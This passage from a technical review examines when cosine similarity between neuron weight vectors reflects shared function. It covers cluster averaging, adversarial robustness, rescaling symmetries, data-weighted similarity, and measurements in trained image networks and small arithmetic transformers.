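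The residuals again explain the difference. At the start, softmax gives each of the ten clusters a probability of about 0.1. The pull on a neuron in the first cluster's group weights active examples from that cluster by 0.9 and those from every other cluster by −0.1. The negative weight applies even to the four other clusters in the same class, so the neuron soon stops firing on them.

However, the two networks also differ in their fixed output weights, which tie each neuron to a class in the first network and to a single cluster in the second. It's therefore unclear how far labels alone would separate the patterns. The same doubt applies to Hong and colleagues' result on breed labels.

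### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Both networks classify new inputs almost perfectly, but small, deliberately chosen changes to an input (adversarial perturbations) more easily cause the averaged one to misclassify it. Suppose there are five clusters in each class and the input is close to a positive centre. Its inner products with the positive centres add up to about $d$, and those with the negative centres add up to about 0. If we subtract a tenth of every positive centre from the input and add a tenth of every negative centre, the first sum falls to $d/2$ and the second rises to $d/2$. A slightly larger change of the same kind flips the averaged network's prediction.

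This perturbation consists of ten perpendicular pieces of length $\sqrt{d}/10$, so its total length is $\sqrt{d/10}$, or $\sqrt{d/k}$ in general. At $d$ = 3072 its length is 17.5, while the input's is about 78. The perturbation works because the five small changes along the positive centres add up in the same averaged neurons, whereas a neuron aligned with a single centre would respond to only one of them.

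Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that no classifier stays accurate against perturbations half as long as the distance between two centres. This limits how much better another classifier could do. Here the limit is 39, more than twice the perturbation length at which the averaged network fails.

For the network trained on cluster labels, Li and colleagues prove robustness to perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$, which is the best possible order. However, their proof covers perturbations up to $\sqrt{d}/10$, which exceeds $\sqrt{d/k}$ only when there are more than 100 clusters. With ten clusters, the evidence for an advantage comes from their experiments.

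### What the experiments found

The main experiment used artificial data with $k$ = 10 clusters, $d$ = 3072 dimensions and $n$ = 1000 training examples. Li and colleagues trained ten neurons for 100 steps from initial weights with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$, then measured the cosine between every neuron and every centre. With two-class labels, each neuron had nearly equal cosines with the five centres of its own class and smaller ones with the others. With cluster labels, each neuron aligned with one centre and hardly at all with the others. The theorem requires a dimension of order $k^{10}$ and a sample of order $k^7$, far larger than those used here, so neurons can average the centres of their class even when its conditions aren't met.

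Li and colleagues conclude that averaging needs a small initialization and a small learning rate, though it persisted with 50,000 examples, with centres of unequal length and with centres that were only nearly perpendicular. After 100 steps, the learned part of each weight vector has a length of about 0.07. The initial part is negligible if the initial weights have a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$, but at $10^{-3}$ it has a length of about 0.055, which lowers the cosine between two neurons that have learned the same average to about 0.6.

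Adversarial training, a standard defence that trains a network on perturbed inputs, partly separated the patterns without changing the labels. It worked best with perturbations of length 40, close to the theoretical limit of 39. The resulting network was much more robust than the ordinary two-label network, but slightly less robust than the one trained on cluster labels.

To test this on photographs, Li and colleagues took ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network trained on CIFAR-10, and replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network of 30 hidden neurons. They trained this new network either on all ten classes or on two classes, each merging five of the original ten. They defined each original class's pattern as its average input to the new network. The cosines again showed that neurons learned an average of the merged classes' patterns when trained with two labels, and separate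 patterns when trained with ten.

This evidence applies only to the last stage of a network. ResNet18 had already learned to separate the ten classes before the two-label training began, so the experiment doesn't show whether a whole network trained on two labels would form ten clusters and then average them.

The researchers averaged the weights of neurons in groups of three before computing cosines. This doesn't undermine the finding, because three neurons that had each learned a single class could match at most three of the five classes. A further experiment on image representations from CLIP is less convincing because the groups contained 100 neurons. If each of those neurons had learned one of five classes at random, their average would also match all five about equally.

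Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks from scratch to compare their robustness. On both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on ten labels stayed more accurate under attack than networks trained on two (odd and even, for the digits). This agrees with the theory, but it can't show that averaging caused the difference without a comparison of the neurons' weights.

### Similar neurons with different jobs

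The neurons in the averaged network are interchangeable, but high similarity doesn't guarantee this. In a network that Li and colleagues constructed by hand, neurons of the same class have similar weight vectors but aren't interchangeable, because each one feeds the output for its own cluster. The network has one neuron per cluster, and each neuron's weight vector is the sum of all the centres in its class, with its own centre counted twice.

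With five clusters in a class, two of these neurons have the coefficients (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1, 1, 1). Their inner product is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 and each has a squared length of 4 + 4 = 8, in units of $d$, so their cosine is 7/8. With $K$ clusters in a class it is

$$\frac{K+2}{K+3},$$

which is about 0.98 for 50 clusters.

Yet the two neurons detect different clusters. An input from the first cluster produces a response of about $2d$ in the first neuron and $d$ in the second, and an input from the second cluster does the reverse. The network identifies the cluster by choosing the largest output, and at $d$ = 3072 the gap is large enough to make the training loss almost zero. If we replaced both neurons with one, the network could no longer distinguish these two clusters.

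Subtracting the average weight vector of the class's five neurons from each of them lowers the cosine between any two from 0.875 to −0.25. The first neuron's coefficients become (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2). The large part that the neurons share can be used to identify an input's class, and the small individual parts to identify its cluster.

Li and colleagues built this network to show that fitting cluster labels doesn't require neurons to separate the patterns. The network fits those labels almost perfectly, but perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can still make it misclassify inputs. They prove that gradient descent from small initial weights instead reaches a solution whose neurons do separate the patterns. The example therefore shows that a high cosine is compatible with neurons that don't separate the patterns, but it isn't evidence that trained networks often have such neurons.

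### When do neurons learn separate patterns?

The function $G$ from Maennel and colleagues' argument helps to answer this, because neurons with small initial weights turn towards its peaks. Suppose that the training inputs are exactly the cluster centres, rescaled to length 1. For a neuron pointing in direction $u$ between five positive centres, $G$ is then proportional to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot \mu_j)^p,$$

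with $p = 1$ for an ordinary ReLU. A neuron along a single centre scores 1 for every $p$. A neuron along the average scores $5 \times (1/\sqrt{5})^p$, which is 2.24 for $p = 1$, exactly 1 for $p = 2$ and 0.45 for $p = 3$. An ordinary ReLU neuron therefore does best at the average, while a neuron with $p = 3$ does best at a single centre.

Min and Vidal tested such an activation function in their 2024 paper. Their polynomial ReLU is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)^p / \|w\|^{p-1}$, which for $p = 3$ multiplies the ordinary ReLU response by the squared cosine between the neuron and the input. They trained 2,000 neurons on data from ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Six clusters belonged to one class and four to the other, and the labels gave only the class. With ordinary ReLU, the neurons that contributed most to the output aligned only with the two class averages. With $p = 3$, they aligned with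 individual cluster centres, and each of the ten centres had neurons aligned with it. In their later paper, they prove that for $p > 2$, training from small weights leads to a nearly optimally robust classifier of this kind.

When Min and Vidal trained networks on real images to tell odd digits from even ones, the neurons didn't learn individual digits even with the polynomial ReLU. Compared with ordinary ReLU, though, the layer's responses to the images varied along more directions, and the network was more robust.

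The arrangement of the clusters can also prevent averaging, even with ordinary ReLU neurons and only two labels. *Random Feature Amplification* studies four clusters with centres at $\mu_1$, $-\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are perpendicular. The first two clusters have one label and the last two have the other. No linear classifier can separate the two classes in this arrangement, which is known as XOR. Each class's centres average to zero, so there is no average direction to learn, and a ReLU neuron that responds to $\mu_1$ gives zero at $-\mu_1$. The paper proves that nearly every neuron becomes strongly correlated with one of the four centres, even when a small fraction of the labels are wrong.

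In this arrangement, two strongly aligned neurons of the same class have a cosine near 1 if they have learned the same cluster and near −1 if they have learned opposite ones. A cosine near 1 between them therefore indicates a single cluster, unlike in the perpendicular arrangement. The proof requires a small initialization and a large first step, which raises a typical neuron's cosine with a centre from about $1/\sqrt{d}$ to a value that doesn't shrink with the dimension. The proof doesn't guarantee that this value is close to 1.

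Neurons can also average patterns because the network has too few neurons to give each pattern its own. In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) train a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher has $k$ hidden neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 and output weights of 1, and the inputs are Gaussian. If the student has a single neuron, its error is lowest when its weight vector points along the average of the teacher's weight vectors. Its cosine with each of them is then $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is again 0.45 for five teacher neurons.

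The average of several features can be a very good substitute for the separate features. For erf, an S-shaped activation function similar to tanh, the formula for the smallest possible error implies that one student neuron reproduces about 96% of the variance in the output of five teacher neurons. Additional student neurons can reduce the remaining error only by responding to the teacher's neurons differently. In the two-class problem that Li and colleagues study, the averages already fit every label, so separating the clusters would do little to reduce the training error.

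When the student has several neurons but still fewer than the teacher, the result depends on the ratio of their widths. Şimşek and colleagues ran each erf case from 20 random starting points. When the student had less than about 46% as many neurons as the teacher, each student neuron except one copied a different teacher neuron, and the last averaged the remaining teacher neurons. Above about 60%, every student neuron approximately copied a different teacher neuron. Between these ratios, either outcome could occur. Simulations with ReLU gave similar but less exact arrangements.

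In one example, a student network has eight neurons and its teacher has 20. Seven student neurons each match one teacher neuron, and the eighth has a cosine of only 0.28 with each of the remaining 13. All eight student neurons are perpendicular to one another, so the cosines between them don't show that the eighth is a mixture. Low similarity between neurons therefore doesn't prove that each has learned a single pattern.

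With enough neurons, the mixture can disappear. In *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, Zhou and Ge (2024) train a ReLU student that is wider than its teacher, using weight decay that gradually falls to zero. They prove that as the error vanishes, every student neuron either lines up with one teacher neuron or shrinks to zero. Lining up includes pointing in the opposite direction, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ and the student has a linear term that can supply the $z$.

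This separation happens late. The first gradient step only places the student's neurons in the space that the teacher's weight vectors span, and the exact directions emerge once the error is already small. Between these two stages, the proof inserts an artificial step that adjusts the neurons' contributions while holding their directions fixed, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would get from the first stage to the second.

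## When do similar weights and similar behaviour come apart?

The direction of a weight vector depends on the coordinates of the layer's input. In the first hidden layer, these coordinates are measurements such as pixel values. In later layers, they are the outputs of the previous layer's neurons, and a ReLU network can compute exactly the same function with individual outputs rescaled and the weights on them adjusted to compensate. This can change the cosine similarity between two neurons without changing their behaviour.

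### Rescaling the previous layer

Dividing a hidden ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output a tenth as large, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 cancels that change. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of all weight settings that such changes can reach a scale orbit. All weight settings in an orbit give the network the same function.

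Suppose two neurons read from the same two neurons in the previous layer, with weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. If we divide the first earlier neuron's output by 10 and multiply the weights on it by 10, the vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine rises to 99/101 ≈ 0.98. If we instead multiply that output by 10 and divide the weights on it by 10, the vectors become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), with a cosine of about −0.98. In both cases, the two neurons give the same outputs as before on every input to the network.

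Rescaling a single neuron changes the cosine less in a wide layer. If two perpendicular weight vectors each have 1,000 entries of 1 or −1, multiplying one coordinate by 10 in both moves their cosine only to about 0.09 or −0.09. Multiplying it by 100 moves the cosine to about 0.91 or −0.91.

Rescaling multiplies each pair of matching entries in two neurons' weight vectors by the same number, so vectors that are exactly parallel stay parallel and their cosine stays at 1. If the cosine is 0.98, rescaling can change it.

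This problem does not affect first-layer weight vectors. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the general rule, in which every neuron has a positive factor $\lambda$ and the weight from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$ is multiplied by $\lambda_v/\lambda_u$. The factor is fixed at 1 for the network's inputs, so each first-layer weight vector is multiplied by a single positive number and keeps its direction. Most of the theory in the earlier sections concerns this layer.

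The cosine similarity between first-layer neurons depends on how researchers normalize the data. If they divide one input by 10 before training, the network needs a weight ten times as large on that input to compute the same function. Gradient descent may not find that weight, because its gradient is a tenth as large. Normalization therefore affects both the function the network learns and the cosines between its neurons.

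### Weighting the cosine by the data

The cosine also doesn't account for correlations between inputs. Two neurons with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, and each responds to only one input. If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, so do the neurons' responses before the ReLU. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often strongly correlated.

We can correct for both scale and correlation by using the covariance matrix $S$ of the layer's inputs:

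$$\mathrm{sim}_S(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1^\top S\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top S\, w_1)(w_2^\top S\, w_2)}}.$$

This data-weighted similarity is the correlation between $w_1 \cdot x$ and $w_2 \cdot x$ over the data. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, it equals the ordinary cosine.

It also survives rescaling. If a diagonal matrix $D$ changes each input from $x$ to $Dx$, the weight vectors must change to $D^{-1}w$ to keep the same responses, and the covariance becomes $DSD$. The numerator is then

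$$w_1^\top D^{-1}(DSD)D^{-1}w_2 = w_1^\top S\,w_2,$$

and the same cancellation occurs in the denominator. In the example with (10, 1) and (10, −1), suppose the original inputs were uncorrelated with variance 1. The rescaled input has variance 0.01, so the numerator is 100 × 0.01 − 1 = 0, as it was before.

The correction can also lower a high cosine. The weight vectors (1.1, −0.9) and (0.9, −1.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but with two inputs of variance 1 and correlation 0.99, their data-weighted similarity is −0.33. Both neurons respond mainly to the difference between the inputs, which hardly varies. Most of the variation in their responses comes from the sum of the inputs, to which they give small weights of opposite sign.

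*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends using quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates. For a similar reason, *Convergent Learning* (2015) compares neurons' outputs by correlation, which doesn't depend on the scale of each unit's activations. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) deals with a related problem in choosing which neurons to remove. Rescaling neurons can change their ranking by output variance, but it doesn't change each neuron's output variance multiplied by the squared length of its outgoing weights.

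The correction needs data, and the same two neurons can have a high data-weighted similarity on one dataset and a low one on another. *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead uses the plain cosine, because it takes little enough computation to calculate after every pass through the training data. Jin, Yi and Huang (2022) argue in *Neuronal Correlation* that weight cosines can be used to estimate how strongly neurons' outputs correlate. They support this with experiments, but they measure output correlation as an average over all the pairs in a layer, which can be accurate even if the estimates for individual pairs are too high or too low.

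### What the ReLU does to the angle

The data-weighted similarity compares responses before the ReLU, which then sets the negative ones to zero. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the neurons have no bias, the angle $t$ between two weight vectors determines how similar their outputs are. Both neurons fire on a share $(\pi - t)/(2\pi)$ of inputs, a fact that *Learning Distributions Generated by One-Layer ReLU Networks* (2019) uses to recover angles from outputs. The cosine between their outputs, taken over all inputs, is

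$$\frac{\sin t + (\pi - t)\cos t}{\pi}.$$

The formula comes from the arc-cosine kernels of Cho and Saul, which *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) reviews. Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher (2017), in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs*, prove that it holds for any distribution that is the same in every direction and has finite variance. They state it for two inputs and random weights, but swapping inputs and weights doesn't change $w \cdot x$, so it also applies to two neurons and random inputs.

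| Cosine between weight vectors | Angle | Inputs on which both fire | Cosine between outputs | Correlation between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 43% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 33% | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 90° | 25% | 0.32 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 17% | 0.11 | −0.31 |
| −1 | 180° | 0% | 0 | −0.47 |

Two ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors have an output cosine of 0.32 because ReLU outputs are never negative. Their responses are independent, so their correlation, which subtracts the average output first, is 0. An output cosine of 0.32 is therefore not evidence of a shared feature.

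The same formula works for correlated Gaussian inputs with mean zero if $t$ is the angle whose cosine is the data-weighted similarity. For example, if two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an output cosine of 0.99.

Neurons with parallel weight vectors can produce different outputs if their biases differ. Suppose two neurons have the same weight vector of length 1, but the first fires when $w \cdot x$ exceeds 0 and the second only when it exceeds 2. On standard normal inputs, the first fires 50% of the time and the second 2.3% of the time. The cosine similarity between their outputs is 0.42, about the same as for two bias-free neurons whose weight vectors are 79 degrees apart. A nonzero input mean has a similar effect, because it shifts $w \cdot x$ by a constant. The data-weighted similarity doesn't reflect either effect, because adding a constant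 doesn't change a covariance.

### Normalization and linear layers

Batch normalization subtracts each neuron's average total over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. The network then usually multiplies the result by a trained gain and adds a trained shift. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), points out that multiplying a neuron's weights by a positive number doesn't affect the normalized total. The length of the weight vector therefore doesn't indicate how strongly the neuron responds. A bias added before the normalization has no effect either, and the shift sets the neuron's threshold.

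The gain can be negative. If two neurons have identical weights and zero shifts but gains of 1 and −1, one fires when the total is above average and the other when it is below. Their weight vectors have a cosine of 1, but they never fire on the same input. We have to combine the gain, shift, average and standard deviation into one effective weight vector and bias per neuron before we can compare such neurons fairly.

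Neurons can still be rescaled in a ReLU network that uses normalization. Dividing one neuron's gain and shift by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights from that neuron by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. This also holds for layer normalization, which normalizes across the neurons in a layer on one example, if each neuron then has its own trained gain and shift.

Without a non-linear function between two layers, the weights can change even more freely without affecting the output. Zhao and colleagues show that any invertible matrix can then transform the first layer's outputs, if its inverse is applied to the next layer's weights. Attention in a transformer has the same freedom because it depends only on inner products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Transforming the query weights with an invertible matrix and changing the key weights to compensate leaves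 the attention unchanged. Two neurons that produce entries of the query can therefore have almost any cosine, unless their weights are exactly parallel.

In a tanh network, the only comparable symmetry for a single neuron is a sign flip. This changes the sign of the same coordinate in both of the next-layer weight vectors being compared, so it doesn't change their cosine. If there are no trained gains between the layers, the cosine doesn't depend on an arbitrary scale, though correlated inputs can still make it misleading.

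### Neurons that respond to several patterns

A single cosine may not show which patterns two neurons share. Like the two cat-breed neurons earlier, neurons with weight vectors $\mu_1 + \mu_2$ and $\mu_1 + \mu_3$ have a cosine of 0.5 if the three patterns are perpendicular to each other and equally long.

Suppose each input contains one pattern. If the shared pattern appears 90 times and each of the others 10 times, the cosine between the neurons' outputs is 90/100 = 0.9. With the same weight vectors, the cosine falls to 0.1 if the shared pattern appears 10 times and each of the others 90 times.

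Neurons can also share a pattern when their cosine is 0. Weight vectors $\mu_1 + \mu_2$ and $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ are perpendicular because their agreement on $\mu_1$ adds 0.5 to the cosine and their disagreement on $\mu_2$ subtracts 0.5. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe a method that can reveal such cancellations in word vectors. They use independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary as independently as possible, and write the cosine as a sum of one contribution per direction. They also derive the distribution of contributions expected by chance, which helps to identify the directions that matter. To apply this method to weight vectors, we would first need to find directions that correspond to patterns in the layer's input.

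### The critique of cosine similarity in embeddings

The best-known warning about arbitrary scales comes from research on recommender systems. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) study linear models that predict which items a user will choose. These models represent each user and each item by a vector, called an embedding, and the prediction is the inner product of the user's and the item's embeddings. An item's embedding is also the weight vector of the linear output neuron that predicts that item, so the warning applies directly to comparisons between neurons.

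If the training penalty depends only on the predictions, we can multiply any coordinate of the user embeddings by a number and divide the same coordinate of the item embeddings by it. The predictions and the penalty stay the same, but the cosines between items change. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of scaling makes the embeddings of any two different items perpendicular, and another gives quite different cosines.

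Weight decay, which penalizes the two sets of embeddings separately, fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique. But Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, with embeddings of 50 dimensions. The cosines between items varied widely across three reasonable choices of scale and the unique solution from weight decay. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, because regularization may differ between layers, but they tested only linear models.

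Word frequency can also affect cosines. In a regression on 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that the cosine between their embeddings fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. At that rate, the cosine between two uses with the same meaning would be about 0.1 lower for a word 1,000 times as common.

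Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the mathematics of Steck and colleagues but blames the training objective instead of the cosine. Bouhsine argues that the scale is no longer arbitrary if training keeps every item embedding at length 1, because rescaling would violate that constraint. Some widely used models, including CLIP, normalize their embeddings during training.

His proof has a gap, though. For example, two items with embeddings (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are perpendicular. Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5. Dividing the user embeddings' coordinates by the same factors keeps the predictions unchanged. Such rescalings are usually impossible when there are many more items than dimensions.

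But linear models also allow changes that mix coordinates. In 50 dimensions, such a change has 50 × 51/2 = 1,275 free parameters, not counting rotations, which don't affect cosines. Requiring 1,000 items to have length 1 adds only 1,000 constraints, which can't fix all the parameters. Normalizing only the item embeddings would therefore leave the cosines arbitrary in a simulation the size of the one Steck and colleagues ran.

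Bouhsine also concedes that batch normalization, dropout and weight decay each implicitly set a scale in deep networks, and that normalizing vectors after training can't undo this. Computing the cosine between two hidden neurons normalizes their weight vectors after training, so his defence covers few of the comparisons in this report.

### How many similar neurons does a function need?

Even in the first hidden layer, where the scale of the inputs is fixed, the function a network computes doesn't determine how many of its neurons point in the same direction. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) work out what stays the same when the weights of a network with one hidden layer change but its function doesn't. They append each neuron's bias to its weight vector and group neurons whose extended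 vectors $\bar w_k$ lie along the same line, in either direction. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = |z|/2 + z/2$, opposite neurons share the non-linear part $|z|/2$ and differ only by a linear function, so they belong in the same group.

For each line, the total

$$\beta = \sum_k a_k \|\bar w_k\|$$

is the same in every network that the symmetries they consider connect. If $\beta$ is not zero, each of these networks must have at least one neuron on that line. Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their symmetries account for every network with the same function, and *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) describes the number of such symmetries as an open question.

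Several neurons with the same input weights can replace one neuron if their output weights add up to the same total. Suppose a function needs two perpendicular ReLU neurons, and we build it with a layer of 20. We could use ten copies of each and divide their output weights by ten, in which case 90 of the 190 pairs have a cosine of 1. We could also use 19 copies of one neuron, with their output weights divided by 19, and a single copy of the other, which gives 171 such pairs. Or we could keep one copy of each and add 18 neurons that point in any direction but have output weights of zero. All three networks compute the same function.

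These extra neurons also change how the layer represents inputs. Theiss and colleagues measure how similar a layer's representations of different inputs are, then correlate these similarities with a reference set, such as one measured in a brain. For 100 inputs that are linearly independent once the constant 1 is appended to each, adding at most 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum is enough to bring the correlation with almost any reference arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing the function.

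Choosing the network with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases removes much of this freedom. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all such networks that are wide enough have the same similarities between inputs, and only neurons on lines with a non-zero $\beta$ contribute. But if we replace one neuron with four copies and halve each copy's incoming and output weights, both the function and the sum of squares stay the same. Weight decay can therefore make the directions in a layer informative, but it doesn't determine how many neurons share each direction.

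Training can also fill the largest group with neurons that do nothing. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) trains eight ReLU neurons to imitate one teacher neuron on Gaussian inputs. All eight start in the same direction and contribute equally to the output. If they also have the same balance between incoming and output weights, they all turn to the teacher's direction and still contribute equally.

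Wang then gives one neuron a larger output weight and smaller incoming weights, and does the opposite to the other seven, without changing the initial function. Now only the first neuron learns the teacher's direction. The contributions of the other seven vanish, but their weight vectors keep a length of about 5.7. These seven start and stay identical, so 21 of the 28 pairs have a cosine of 1. The network learns the same function as before, but it doesn't use the direction that most of its neurons share. Wang proves that this happens when the starting angle from the teacher is at most 60 degrees and the imbalance is large enough.

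### When the plain cosine is reliable

The plain cosine works best in the first layer, when the inputs have equal variance and little correlation. Many theoretical models assume such inputs, and researchers can produce them by whitening, a linear transformation that makes the covariance matrix proportional to the identity.

Inputs don't have to be perfectly white. Let $\kappa$ be the largest variance of the inputs along any direction divided by the smallest. If two neurons have a plain cosine of $c$, Wielandt's inequality, a standard result in linear algebra, guarantees that

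$$\mathrm{sim}_S(w_1, w_2) \ge \frac{1 - \kappa q}{1 + \kappa q}, \qquad q = \frac{1-c}{1+c}.$$

With a cosine of 0.99 and $\kappa = 4$, the data-weighted similarity is at least 0.96. With $\kappa = 100$, this lower bound falls to 0.33, and raising it to 0.9 would require a cosine of about 0.999. Before comparing any neurons in a deeper layer, researchers can calculate $\kappa$ from the previous layer's outputs to find out how far to trust a cosine.

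## What similarities have been measured in trained networks?

Researchers usually publish the cosines between a layer's neurons as a colour map with one square for each pair, and seldom report how many pairs exceed a given value. To judge such a map, we need to know how large the cosines would be by chance. The table gives the spread for several layers researchers have examined.

| Network | Layer | Weight vectors | Dimension | Standard deviation of a random cosine |
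|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer convolutional network | convolutional | 32 | 9 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-18 | first convolutional | 64 | 147 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-18 | last convolutional | 512 | 4,608 | 0.015 |
| ResNet-18 at double width | first residual block | 128 | 1,152 | 0.03 |
| Two-layer transformer | query weights | 64 | 400 | 0.05 |

### Image networks

Xu and colleagues trained a network with a single convolutional layer of 32 tanh kernels, each 3×3, on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The initial weights had a standard deviation of about $10^{-8}$, more than ten million times smaller than usual for kernels of this size. Training stopped when the network classified every training image correctly, and its test accuracy was then 97.62%.

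The kernels showed no groups at the start of training, but by the end they had gathered along two opposite directions. If they had split evenly and aligned perfectly, 240 of the 496 pairs would have a cosine of 1 and the other 256 a cosine of −1. By chance, only two or three pairs would lie beyond ±0.8, so the kernels' low dimension can't explain the result. The very small initial weights probably matter, as they did in Pinson's experiment on CIFAR-10. The theory of early alignment applies only loosely here, because the Adam optimizer adjusts the step size separately for each weight and its updates therefore aren't simple sums of training inputs.

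Xu and colleagues also passed all 70,000 images through the layer and compared the kernels' outputs. The outputs formed sharper groups than the weights did. Training created these groups, since the outputs showed none beforehand, but the images may account for some of the extra sharpness. Correlations between neighbouring pixels can also make outputs alike, so the kernels did not necessarily have more in common than their weights suggest.

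Their second example is a publicly available ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Filters in the last convolutional layer formed pronounced groups, but those in the first layer did not. This agrees with Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that kernels spread over fewer directions in deeper layers.

The last layer's weight vectors have 4,608 dimensions, so large cosines are very unlikely to arise by chance. The scales of the previous layer's outputs could still affect these cosines, but Xu and colleagues also found groups when they compared the filters' outputs on 512 images. Rescaling the previous layer leaves these outputs unchanged, so it can't have produced the groups. This is better evidence than the MNIST experiment that condensation occurs in practical networks, although a colour map doesn't show how many of the 512 filters belong to a group. Xu and colleagues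 describe condensation as a tendency and don't expect extreme condensation in every network.

*A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* had earlier looked for clusters of neurons in networks with 50 hidden neurons, ordinary random initial weights and no regularization. Each network learned to distinguish two classes. The neurons formed two clusters for the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, two for aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10, and four for the digits 0 and 1 in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The four clusters may arise because house numbers can be lighter or darker than their background. Each digit would then supply two nearly opposite patterns, much like the XOR arrangement, but the paper doesn't test this.

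These counts come from plots made by multidimensional scaling, which places neurons in a plane so that the distances between them match their cosines as closely as possible. A plane can hold at most three points that are all equally far apart, so a plot of ten perpendicular groups would have to distort the distances between them, and some groups could overlap. The plots are therefore better for showing that neurons have clustered than for counting the clusters.

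Clustering was weaker in larger networks. In the same paper, researchers trained ResNet-18 networks with two and four times the usual number of filters to distinguish aeroplanes from cars, reaching test accuracies of 95.75% and 93.8%. They plotted the filters after 20 epochs and picked out two clusters by hand. In the first residual block of the narrower network, the average cosine between a filter and its cluster's centre was about 0.62 in one cluster and about 0.7 in the other. The cosine between the two centres was about −0.72.

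A filter's cosine with the centre of its own cluster overstates how similar it is to the other filters, because the filter itself helps to determine the centre. If the centre is the average of ten unrelated filters of equal length, each still has a cosine of about 0.32 with it. For a large cluster, average cosines of 0.62 and 0.7 with the centre correspond to averages of only about 0.38 and 0.49 between pairs of filters. These values are well above chance in 1,152 dimensions, but two such filters are far from interchangeable. The researchers also chose the filters because they looked close together, so selection may account for some of the similarity. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a cosine of −0.72 between the centres, because the centres of two unrelated groups would be almost perpendicular.

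The paper's explanation is that real images contain more patterns than the artificial data in its simulations and the networks have fewer spare filters, so filters can learn different patterns or mixtures of them without forming tight clusters. The wider network clustered more strongly, as this explanation predicts, but the comparison involves only two networks.

For one filter in each network, the researchers also measured whether early gradients kept pointing in the same direction. They averaged the gradients over steps 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30. The cosines between these three averages ranged from 0.51 to 0.75 in the narrower network and from 0.69 to 0.91 in the wider one. This supports the assumption that a neuron's gradient changes direction slowly at first. It doesn't show that different filters have gradients in the same direction, and it may not hold for all filters, because the researchers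 chose ones that ended up close to the centre of a cluster.

In the paper's simulation where no single pattern correlated with the label, the best neuron matched the sum of the relevant patterns no better than chance. Its cosine with that sum was 0.253, which is more than five standard deviations above zero for random directions in 500 dimensions. But this neuron was the best of several hundred, and training had confined their weight vectors to the 100 dimensions that the inputs occupied. The best of 300 random directions in 100 dimensions would reach about 0.29.

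### Transformers

The measurements in transformers come from small models trained on arithmetic. Xu, Lin and colleagues gave a transformer sequences of nine numbers in which one number, the key, is followed by two numbers that stand for instructions. The other six numbers are irrelevant. The four instructions are to add 5, add 1, subtract 2 or subtract 8. If the key is 57 and the instructions are "add 5" and "subtract 2", the correct answer is 60.

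The researchers trained the model on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of instructions and held out the two that combine "subtract 2" with "subtract 8". The model can subtract 10 on these two pairs if it has learned what each instruction does, but not if it has memorized each pair separately.

The transformer had two layers with one attention head each. Its initial query and key weights had a standard deviation of about 0.056, close to a conventional scale. Xu, Lin and colleagues trained it twice from the same starting weights and on the same data, once without weight decay and once with a coefficient of 0.8, which is several times larger than usual for language models. They computed cosines between the 64 rows of each query and key matrix. Weight decay shrank the weights in these matrices and aligned their rows in both layers, and the model trained with it was substantially more accurate on the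 held-out pairs.

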